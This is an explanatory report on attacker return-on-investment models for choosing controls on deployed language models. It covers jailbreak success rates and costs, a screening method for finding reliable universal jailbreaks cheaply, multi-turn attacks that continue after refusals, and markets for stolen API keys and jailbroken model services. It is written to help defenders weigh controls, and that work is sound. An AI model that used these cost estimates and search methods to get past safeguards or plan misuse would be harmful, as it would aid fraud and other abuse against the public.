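# Attacker return-on-investment models for choosing controls on deployed language models

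## What is an attacker return-on-investment model, and why would a defender want one?

An attacker return-on-investment model estimates what an attack costs the attacker, what it brings in, and whether the difference makes it worth running. Security researchers have used such models since the late 1990s to think about safes, servers, spam and stolen passwords. The models also apply to the misuse of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code in response to instructions. A defender has a limited budget, and a measure can annoy attackers without stopping any of them. The model helps the defender predict which measures will stop attackers before paying for them.

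### Language models, misuse and controls

A deployed language model is one that customers or the public can use. Usually a company runs it on its own servers and sells access through a chat application or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests automatically. The company can monitor the traffic and cut a customer off. It can't do either with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

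People misuse language models for fraud, hacking and sometimes worse. A misuse campaign is the whole operation, from getting access to collecting the proceeds, and the model is only one part of it. A fraudster who has a model write the letters still has to find addresses, send the messages and turn a victim's payment into money that is safe to spend.

Companies use several controls against attackers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. An attacker can bypass it with a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should have refused. A universal jailbreak works repeatedly, on most harmful requests in a domain. Classifiers are separate programs that screen the conversation. An input classifier screens the request before the model answers, and an output classifier screens the answer and can block it. Account bans shut out customers the company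 has caught, who then need another account. Identity checks require a phone number, a payment card or a passport for access, and rate limits cap how much one account can request in an hour or a day.

These controls all cost money, and most also inconvenience honest customers. Each affects a different part of the attacker's costs and income, so it helps to write them down.

### The profit equation

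For an attacker who wants money, the basic model is one line:

**profit = N·q·v − F − N·c − E**

- N is the number of targets the campaign reaches.
- q is the conversion rate, the share of targets that yield a payoff.
- v is the net take per victim.
- F is the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once, however many targets follow.
- c is the marginal cost, which the attacker pays for each additional target.
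- E is the expected penalty: the chance of getting caught times what that would cost.

Return on investment is profit divided by total cost, F + N·c + E.

The word "net" in the definition of v is important. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research shows why in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, using the example of stolen bank passwords. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. The thief therefore needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. A mule can be used once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Mules are scarcer than passwords, which would explain why stolen credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Herley says the costs must include finding the victims and cashing out, and the gain must be averaged over every attempt, including the failures.

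In a hypothetical campaign, an attacker reaches 10,000 targets, and 0.1% of them pay, each worth $300 net. The attacker spends $500 on setup and five cents per target, and faces no risk of a penalty. The ten victims bring in $3,000 and the costs total $1,000, so the profit is $2,000 and the return is 200%.

The break-even point is the number of targets at which income equals cost. Each target brings in 30 cents on average (q·v) and costs five, which leaves 25 cents towards the fixed cost. The attacker therefore needs F/(q·v − c) = 500/0.25 = 2,000 targets to break even. If the conversion rate were 0.01%, each target would bring in three cents on average and still cost five, so the campaign would lose money at any scale.

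Changing one term at a time shows where the campaign is fragile:

| Change to the invented campaign | Break-even, in targets | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | $2,000 | 200% |
| Fixed cost doubles to $1,000 | 4,000 | $1,500 | 100% |
| Marginal cost doubles to $0.10 | 2,500 | $1,500 | 100% |
| Conversion rate halves to 0.05% | 5,000 | $500 | 50% |
| Reach falls to 4,000 targets | 2,000 | $500 | 71% |
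| Expected penalty rises to $1,000 | 6,000 | $1,000 | 50% |

At this size, doubling the fixed cost reduces profit by the same amount as doubling the marginal cost, but in a larger campaign the marginal cost matters more. With 100,000 targets, the profit is $24,500. Doubling the fixed cost lowers it to $24,000, while doubling the marginal cost lowers it to $19,500. So a safeguard that an attacker can beat once and for all, for instance with a universal jailbreak, adds a fixed cost that big operators barely notice. A ban that forces the attacker to buy a new account every few hundred messages adds a marginal cost, and the total grows with the operation.

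Profit and return can also rank two campaigns in opposite orders. Compared with the invented campaign, which costs $1,000 and earns a profit of $2,000, a bigger one that costs $20,000 and earns a profit of $10,000 makes five times the money at a quarter of the return. An attacker with only $1,000 cannot run the bigger campaign. When capital is this scarce, return is the more useful measure because it shows how fast a small stake grows. An attacker with $20,000 would prefer to run twenty copies of the small campaign for a profit of $40,000, but that takes 200,000 fresh targets. If fresh targets cannot be found, the bigger campaign earns more. A control that raises the upfront cost can therefore shut out poor attackers even where the campaign would still be profitable.

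### Where the idea comes from

In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) showed how to put a price on an attack. The attacker's goal is the root of a tree, and the ways of reaching it are the branches. If the branches are alternatives, the goal costs as much as the cheapest one. If an attack needs several steps together, their costs add up. The owner of a safe that holds $100,000 can ignore every route that costs more than that.

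Schneier then uses the tree to test a countermeasure. In his example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay, the bribe goes up to $80,000, but the cost of getting into the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to threaten someone for that amount. Any control on a language model is likewise worth no more than the difference in cost between the route it protects and the next cheapest route. The tree doesn't include the attacker's income. It gives the price of one attack on one target, but leaves out the number of targets and the conversion rate.

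Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, approach the problem from the defender's side. They define the net benefit of security spending as the reduction in the probability that an attack succeeds, times the chance that an attack occurs, times the potential loss, minus the money spent. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar spent reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar.

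In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a firm could lose $400,000 from a breach that is certain to happen if the system is left unprotected. Under their assumption about how well spending reduces risk, the firm should spend $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach and so cuts the expected loss by $200,000. They prove that for two broad families of formulas linking spending to breaches, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In one of those families, the firm should spend nothing on its most vulnerable assets, because protecting them costs too much for what it achieves. The 37% limit depends on those formulas and on there being no new fixed costs, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds more widely. They also exclude catastrophic losses.

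The important simplification here is that Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed. In their model, security makes attacks fail but does not deter attackers from trying.

In *Evaluating Information Security Investments from Attackers Perspective*, Cremonini and Martini (2005) define "return on attack" as the attacker's expected gain divided by the cost of succeeding. A control that stops a share of attacks reduces this ratio by the same share. For example, stopping 75% of attacks makes each success four times as expensive.

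Cremonini and Martini compare two ways for a firm to deal with unskilled intruders who cost it $1,000 a year. Hardened operating systems stop 75% of the attacks for $300, and intrusion detection stops about a third for $100. (Their text swaps the two prices, but their results require them this way round.) Detection has the higher return on investment, at 233% against 150%. But hardening reduces the intruder's return on attack more, from 10 to 2.5, while detection reduces it only to about 6.6. Cremonini and Martini conclude that hardening may send the intruder elsewhere, while detection leaves the firm an attractive target. That is plausible, but their example doesn't establish it, because an attack with a return of 2.5 is still profitable and they chose the starting value of 10 only for illustration.

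In their other, more convincing example, a firm loosens its firewall, which halves both the firewall's effectiveness, from 90% to 45%, and its running cost. The defender's return on investment stays the same, but the attacker's return increases by a factor of five and a half.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) set out to explain why most feasible attacks were not happening. They cite a survey in which 20% of users had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, along with estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year. Those figures would make no sense if security were only as strong as its weakest link.

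Florêncio and Herley answer that an attacker who goes after a crowd earns the crowd's average, so an easy victim is no use to an attacker who cannot identify that victim beforehand. Their equation is close to the one above. It multiplies the chance of success by the gain for each person attacked, adds up the results, reduces the total by the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud, and subtracts the cost of reaching everyone.

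They give the example of an attacker who tries the name of a customer's dog as the bank password. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name as their password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in a million. It is simple enough for anyone to run, so suppose a hundred people do, and they all get into the same accounts and split the money. If each account holds $100, each attacker can expect a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. Nobody measured these percentages, but the return is so small that more accurate ones would hardly change the conclusion.

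An attack can also be unprofitable because the victims have too little worth taking, a cheaper attack does the same job, or the provider catches the fraud afterwards. Florêncio and Herley say fraud detection may be a bank's best investment because it cuts the income from every kind of attack at once. Their model covers strangers who attack in bulk for money. It excludes attacks motivated by revenge, curiosity or spying, and attackers who want one particular person.

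That last exclusion depends on cost. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted ones, which take effort for every user. Language models weaken this distinction because they can do some of the per-user work. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make this argument with an even simpler equation, in which the attacker's return is the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have mostly left small programs alone. If a model cuts the cost of finding flaws, or of tailoring extortion to each victim, some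 of those neglected targets become profitable. Attackers can also tolerate some model errors, since if a tenth of the attempts fail because the model invented a flaw, they lose only a tenth of the value.

Some attacks lose money even when they cost very little to run. If a language model could look up a dog's name for a hundredth of a cent, Florêncio and Herley's attack would still cost a hundred times what it earned.

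### The attacker's return and the defender's return

The attacker's return is their profit per dollar spent. The return on a control is the reduction in the defender's expected loss per dollar the defender spends. Lowering the attacker's return often does not raise the return on the control.

Suppose fifty attackers each run the invented campaign, and victims lose what the attackers take, $150,000 in all. A control that doubles the marginal cost cuts each attacker's return from 200% to 100%, which still leaves a profit of $1,500. If the attackers have no more profitable alternative, all fifty carry on, the victims lose as much as before, and the return on the control is zero. Now suppose that a limit attackers can't evade holds each campaign below 2,000 targets. All fifty lose money and stop. If that limit costs $30,000, it saves $5 for every dollar spent. Real attackers have different costs,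 so they would drop out a few at a time. Each compares the campaign with the outside option, which is the best that attacker could do without the guarded model.

An attacker's gain can also differ from the victim's loss, so the most profitable campaign may not be the most harmful. Florêncio and Herley point out that someone who sends spam from a hijacked computer may profit while its owner loses almost nothing, and that a vandal can destroy a great deal and earn nothing.

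Defenders also have to decide when to stop spending. The University of Innsbruck project *Measuring Return on Attack* feeds the public prices of software exploits into models like Cremonini and Martini's. It has defenders invest until an attack is no longer profitable, with the caveat that irrational attackers complicate this. That target is easy to understand, but making an attack unprofitable can cost the defender more than the attack would. Under Gordon and Loeb's rule, the defender should stop as soon as the next dollar spent would save less than a dollar, even if some attackers still profit.

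## How much does it cost to get past a model's safeguards?

Getting past the safeguards is one of the costs in the profit equation, and the company that runs the model has more control over it than over most of the others. Most researchers who test safeguards report the attack success rate rather than this cost. The rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets real help from the model. A few researchers have started to count the attacker's effort too, in attempts, computation or dollars. Dollar estimates for leading models in July 2026 run from under $100 to more than $14,000.

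### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose one model writes a defamatory article on the first request, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries gives both models an attack success rate of 100%. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the usual score can hide a tenfold difference in effort.

The attack that looks strongest can also change with the number of tries. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) limited eleven attacks to the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, an attack that uses a second model to refine each request succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while one that tries random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random attack succeeded on 96% and the refining attack on 91.5%.

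The ranking of models can also change when attackers persist after a refusal. Cisco tested 15 closed models, first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker continued after a refusal, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few percent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest success rate in conversations, about 8%. A buyer who compared only the single-message scores would have ranked these models wrongly for persistent attackers.

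### Attempts per success

The simplest correction is to divide effort by success:

**cost per success = average effort per request ÷ success rate**

The average has to include the failed requests, because the attacker pays for those as well.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *TRACE* to test a defence of the same name, which trains a model to consider both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation before it answers. They divide the cost per success with the defence by the cost per success without it, so a ratio of three means that each success costs the attacker three times as much.

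In one of their tests, an automated attacker could make up to ten attempts at each request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defence cut the success rate from 90.8% to 38.3% and raised the average number of attempts from 3.5 to 8.0 (failures apparently count as the full ten). The attacker therefore needs 3.5/0.908 = 3.9 attempts per success without the defence and 8.0/0.383 = 20.9 with it, or 5.4 times as many. Judged by the success rate or the average number of attempts alone, the attacker's work would have seemed only a little over twice as hard.

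The ratio ranged from 3.1 to 122 across seven attacks that unfold over a conversation. The top figure is based on only two successes in 120 requests (1.7%), and a third success would have cut it to about 80. The unit of effort also differs between attacks (turns, fresh attempts, rounds of search), so an attacker can't use the ratios to tell which attack takes the least effort.

A defence that makes attacks harder can also make the model less useful to honest users. STAIR, an earlier defence that Miah and colleagues used for comparison, multiplied the attacker's effort by between 1.6 and 8.1, but the model fully answered only 53% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. With TRACE, it fully answered 93%, the same as with no defence.

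The results in *Fair ASR* show why it matters which calls are counted. Averaged over five models, the attack that needed the fewest calls to the target used 3.9 per request and succeeded on 98.7% of requests, or about four calls per success. Random variation used 42.5 and succeeded on 81.3%, or about 52 per success. But the first attack needs so few calls to the target because it makes many calls to a helper model, while random variation needs no helper. *Fair ASR* found no attack with a helper model that made few calls to both the helper and the target.

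Only calls to the target risk detection, since the attacker can run a helper in private. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that every further call gives the company another chance to notice the attack and step in. If each call carried a 1% chance of losing the account, an attacker would have a 4% chance of losing it over four calls and a 41% chance over 52. Menon and Cheng account for this risk by deducting up to a fifth from the score of a success that took many calls. This deduction seems too small, because an attack that needs 250 calls still scores at least 80% of what an immediate success would. They chose its size without measuring how often attackers get caught.

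### Computation

Attempts differ in how much computation they take. One attack sends a ready-made prompt, while another makes more than a hundred passes through the model before each attempt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any helper model and of the program that judges the answers. A pass through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter (the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word).

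They then let the attack run for up to ten tries and plot the average computation used so far against the share of requests that have succeeded. The main number they take from this risk-compute curve is the computation at which the attack reaches 50% success. To compare attacks that never reach 50%, they use the average height of the curve.

Their most surprising finding concerns alignment training, the later stages of training that are supposed to make a model helpful and safe. Tulu 3, an open family of models with eight billion parameters, is available at each stage. The makers first fine-tune the base model on example answers, then train it on people's preferences between answers, and finally reward it for answers that a program can check. These are the results for the cheapest of three attacks, in trillions of operations:

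| Stage of training | Computation to reach 50% success | Success after ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 100% |
| After example answers | 52.4 | 50% |
| After preferences | 40.9 | 67% |
| After checkable rewards | 25.7 | 90% |

The first stage made the model nearly six times as expensive to break, but the next two undid more than half of that increase. The other two attacks followed the same pattern, never reaching 50% after the first stage but reaching it after each later one. Companies normally release the last version, which may therefore be cheaper to break than the one from two stages earlier. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained few attacks and that all-or-nothing rewards trained the model to undervalue refusals. They didn't test that explanation, and the pattern comes from a single model family.

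Training aimed specifically at safety also gave mixed results. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the computation needed for the least demanding attack from 21.2 trillion operations to 24.5 trillion. But it also let the most demanding attack reach 50%, which that attack couldn't do against the ordinary version. Under Schneier's attack tree, only the least demanding attack counts, so the training raised the computation an attacker needs by about 16%. On the safety-trained model, the computation needed also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Harassment required the most and cybercrime the least.

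Computation is useful for comparing training methods but much less useful for predicting when a fraudster will give up, because at this scale it costs almost nothing. On a single graphics processor, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed between half an hour and an hour to run either of the two cheaper attacks on 200 requests, and three to ten hours to run the expensive one. At an assumed dollar per hour, that is at most half a cent per request for the cheaper attacks and five cents for the expensive one. The models were small and the attacker ran them directly. With a closed model, the attacker pays by the token and cannot see how much computation goes into an answer.

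### The price of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the attacker's cost in dollars. In June and July 2026, the researchers tested four leading closed models on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

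The team began with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 variants, out of more than 100 million possible ones. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, built another 500 by hand. Running every variant on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team filtered them. They first tested each variant on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on the domain's full set of 72.

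| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | In 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. People checked 600 responses from preliminary runs and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures.

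The averages of $58 and $278 are bulk prices. FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and about $5,000 on the one against Gemini, and divided each bill by the number of finds. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, but also needs to know that it is reliable. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate what that attacker would pay:

**expected cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate**

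The price per attempt depends on the length of the messages and on what the company charges for them.

The number of candidates an attacker has to try depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If 20 in a pool of 1,000 would pass, the attacker goes through about 50 before finding one. Timm and colleagues weight each candidate by its chance of passing both a quick screen and a full check. In the full check, they give only partial credit to candidates that work between 50% and 90% of the time.

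The number of attempts per candidate depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. A full check takes 103 attempts, enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the worse one and a 20% risk of rejecting the better one. To save money, the attacker first makes eight attempts and drops any candidate that fails more than half of them. If one candidate in ten survives and gets the remaining 95 attempts, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. At an invented price of three cents per attempt, testing 50 candidates costs 50 × 17.5 × $0.03, or about $26, compared with 50 × 103 × $0.03, or about $155, without the eight-attempt screen.

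Finally, Timm and colleagues correct for near-duplicates. They measure the overlap between two jailbreaks by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any block that every candidate contains. They use these overlaps to calculate how many different jailbreaks the pool effectively contains. Ten equally good jailbreaks count as ten if they share no blocks and as one if their blocks are identical. If every pair has an overlap of 0.2, the ten count as 10²/(10 + 90 × 0.2) = 3.6. They then multiply the estimated cost by the original count divided by the corrected one, which here is 10/3.6 = 2.8.

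This last step is debatable. Timm and colleagues argue that a cluster of similar successful attacks is harder to find than many scattered ones, but an attacker who draws at random from a fixed pool finds the first success just as soon either way. Similarity matters more for how long the weakness lasts, since one repair could block all the near-duplicates at once.

The results by domain are well above the bulk prices:

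| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

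FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a bulk price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, compared with $206 and $954 here. All three prices are for the same model and the same kind of attack. The post also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain tested, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even with expert guidance.

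The figures for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are lower bounds. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, a standard statistical rule puts the true share of working candidates below about three in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An attacker would then need to try at least 333 candidates on average. The figure is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, regardless of the model or whether the screen was used, so it can't be used to tell which of the two stronger models is harder to break, or whether breaking either would cost $15,000 or $15 million.

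FAR.AI's claim that the cost varies "by over a hundredfold" also mixes methods, since it compares the bulk price with the lower bound. On the appendix's scale, Grok's median across the five domains is $164, so the gap is at least 87-fold. The ranking is much more reliable than the prices. Changing the screening rules moves Grok's median anywhere from $120 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300, but Grok stays the cheapest and the two models without a find stay the most expensive.

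It also describes a single point in time, and the models from July already have successors. Newer versions aren't always harder to break. Grok 4.5 blocked the biological jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 overall. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety company Gray Swan has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 and found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Its tracker doesn't estimate how much that pressure costs to apply.

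### What the dollar figures omit

FAR.AI's prices cover only model fees, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker without them would have to collect and adapt the building blocks, write the program that combines them and set up a way to grade the answers. A hundred hours of that work at $50 an hour would cost $5,000, as much as the whole random search against Gemini.

They also leave out account bans. The first round of filtering alone sent each model 40,000 harmful prompts from the random variants, or about 630 for every universal jailbreak in Grok and 2,200 for every one in Gemini. An attacker interested in a single domain would need fewer, but still enough to risk losing accounts. Replacing those accounts adds a cost that depends on the market for stolen and resold access.

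Other omissions make the prices too high. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses. They note that such attacks cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. So a determined attacker might break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in ways this test couldn't detect. An attacker may also accept a jailbreak that works half the time and skip most of the 103 checks.

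A skilled attacker can skip much of the search. Of the variants the red-teamer built, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random variants. An expert could expect to succeed on the first or second try with Grok and by the second or third with Gemini. Model fees would be trivial, so nearly all of the cost would be the expert's time.

Few figures on that time are public. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies reports that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. At an assumed $100 an hour, ten minutes costs $17 and seven hours costs $700. The $700 is more than FAR.AI's screened price in any domain where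 it found a jailbreak.

Davies's team broke every model it tested, while FAR.AI failed against two. These results are compatible. In his talk, Davies refers to work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which are older than the models FAR.AI tested, and a specialist with hours to spend can do things that a fixed list of 1,500 variants can't. His team had also been working on jailbreaks for two years, so a newcomer would probably need longer. Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance, and he credits the improvement to engineering work on the safeguards. If he is right, how hard a model is to jailbreak depends largely on how much of that work the company chooses to do.

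A jailbreak might also make the model's answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) called this loss the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers in their own test were accurate. They cite later work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), which found that the tax disappears as models become more capable.

For an attacker with many targets, the tax would matter more than the price of the jailbreak. In the invented campaign from the previous section, 10,000 targets bring in $3,000. If worse answers cut the conversion rate by a tenth, the attacker would lose $300, slightly more than the $278 bulk price of jailbreaking Gemini. With 100,000 targets, the loss would be $3,000, and the jailbreak would still cost $278. If Zhu and colleagues are right, attackers no longer bear this loss, which used to grow with the number of targets.

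An easy jailbreak may also be useless to an attacker if it adds nothing to what other tools offer. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a draft scale by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that takes this into account. The scale rates, from zero to three, how easy a jailbreak is to find and to deploy, how many kinds of cyberattack it covers, and how much it adds to what attackers can already do. The last rating carries the most weight. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

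### Spreading the cost over many targets

A reusable jailbreak is a fixed cost, so its cost per target is the price divided by the number of targets:

| Cost of the jailbreak | 1,000 targets | 10,000 targets | 100,000 targets | 1 million targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $58 | 5.8 cents | 0.58 cents | 0.06 cents | 0.006 cents |
| $278 | 28 cents | 2.8 cents | 0.28 cents | 0.03 cents |
| $14,200 | $14.20 | $1.42 | 14 cents | 1.4 cents |

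FAR.AI didn't test fraud, so these prices are only illustrative here. In the invented campaign, each target brings in 25 cents before the fixed cost is subtracted. A $278 jailbreak lowers the profit on 10,000 targets from $2,000 to $1,722, which would discourage almost no one. A $14,200 jailbreak turns that profit into a $12,200 loss. But if the attacker can reach 100,000 targets, the more expensive jailbreak only reduces the profit from $24,500 to $10,300.

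The figures in the table hold only if the jailbreak keeps working. If the company closes it, the attacker has to pay for another, and the cost then grows with the number of targets. At 25 cents per target, a $278 jailbreak has to keep working for 1,112 targets to pay for itself, a $58 one for 232, and a $14,200 one for 56,800. A company that closed each jailbreak within its first thousand targets would make the $278 kind unprofitable for this attacker without making it any harder to find.

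Fixing jailbreaks one at a time would achieve little on Grok 4.5, where the expert-guided search found 385, because the attacker would already have another ready. The company would have to repair the weaknesses that many jailbreaks share, and the overlap that Timm and colleagues measured between jailbreaks would help it do this.

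## What do criminals pay for access to models?

In advertisements from 2026, sellers offered access to leading commercial models for 3% to 60% of the official price. Some criminals pay nothing because they steal the access themselves. These prices matter to defenders because they determine how much a ban costs a criminal. A fraudster who has to pay $200 for each new account can't afford to lose many, while one who pays $6 may hardly notice the loss.

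### Stolen keys

An API key is a long password that a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can run the model at the customer's expense. The security company Sysdig reported this kind of theft in May 2024 and called it LLMjacking, a term that also covers the theft of computing power.

A thief can often find a key for almost nothing. According to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026), Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on the public internet. Many website owners had published their keys for harmless purposes, such as displaying a map, but the keys also began to work for Gemini when someone enabled it in the same project. Google says it now blocks leaked keys when someone tries to use them to access Gemini.

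Malware also supplies stolen credentials. In August 2026 a Telegram channel gave away data stolen from 5,871 infected computers to attract subscribers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that the data contained 24 valid API keys for four AI services and 164 unexpired login tokens for Anthropic. A login token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies it may not need the password. Not every unexpired token works, because some companies lock affected accounts or accept connections only from their own network.

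Victims of LLMjacking have been charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total before they cut off the thief. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes these figures from a report that Google's threat analysts and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published on 2 November 2026, based partly on break-ins that Mandiant had investigated that year. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 per call, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

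Companies call in Mandiant after serious incidents, so these cases show how large a bill can get but are weak evidence of its typical size. The daily figure also isn't new, since CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reported Sysdig's estimate of more than $100,000 a day in 2024.

### Resold accounts

Many thieves pass the access on to others instead of using it themselves. Google describes one group that breaks into companies and another that runs "LLM mixers", which pool stolen access and sell it by subscription. One mixer, Jet Night, advertises unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate plan. Google believes Jet Night can make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, since other sellers offer larger discounts by different means, but Google also found that the thief behind the 500,000 calls was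 supplying Jet Night.

Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, one of the cheaper sellers, which charges 5–15% of the official per-token price for Anthropic's models. According to its website, it routes its customers' requests through accounts with free introductory credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers. A status page that the operators had left exposed listed 881 users, 872 of them active.

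At 5–15% of the list price, $100 of credit resells for $5–$15, so the seller loses money if the fake account costs more than that. Amazon offers another $100 to customers who complete certain tasks, which raises the break-even cost to $10–$30. An identity check that added $30 to the cost of every fake account would therefore make reselling the credit unprofitable, even if forgers could still pass the check.

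Okta recommends passkeys, login credentials tied to a device, and claims they would make mass sign-ups unprofitable. Okta sells products that support passkeys but doesn't estimate how much they would add to the cost of a fake account, so it's unclear whether they would reach $30.

Across the wider grey market, Okta found discounts of 70–90%. Google's researchers found the biggest reported discount, 97%, on underground markets, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Individual subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude cost up to $200 a month, so a 97% discount would reduce the top price to $6 a month.

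Some buyers are ordinary programmers rather than criminals, and their demand affects the prices that fraudsters pay. Okta notes that many buyers are in China, where American companies don't offer their best models, and that Chinese-language sellers appear to outnumber the English-language criminal ones.

### Hijacked servers

An attacker who breaks into a company's cloud account can also use its computers to run an open-weight model, beyond any provider's control. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects an espionage group linked to China of doing this.

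Other attackers search for models that owners have left open to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were probes or attempts to use stolen keys, so the count is better evidence of how widely attackers search than of how much computing power they obtain.

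Hijacked computing power has no obvious market price when the thief is also the user. An attacker who has already broken into a system for another reason can use it to run an open-weight model at almost no extra cost, instead of renting graphics processors. This lowers the cost of using an open-weight model instead of Claude or ChatGPT, and better safeguards on those services can't change that cost.

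### Services built on jailbroken models

Criminals who can't jailbreak a model themselves can subscribe to a service that has done it for them. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. It found 14 services on sale in 2023 across nine underground marketplaces and forums, some built on jailbroken commercial models and others on models without safeguards. WormGPT cost €109 a month, and the most expensive, BLACKHATGPT, cost $199. Two services charged by the message, FreedomGPT at 10 cents and DarkGPT at 1.6 cents. For comparison, a ready-made computer worm cost $399.

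Lin and colleagues also traced payments to two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT and put its revenue at $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or nearly $16,000 a month. This is probably too high. They value 0.241 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, but bitcoin stayed below $31,000 throughout that period. The two amounts they add, $26,783 and $1,542, look like the October 2023 prices of one bitcoin and one ether. At those prices, the 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether that WormGPT received were worth about $10,200. That is an average of $121 for each of the 84 payments, which is close to the advertised monthly price.

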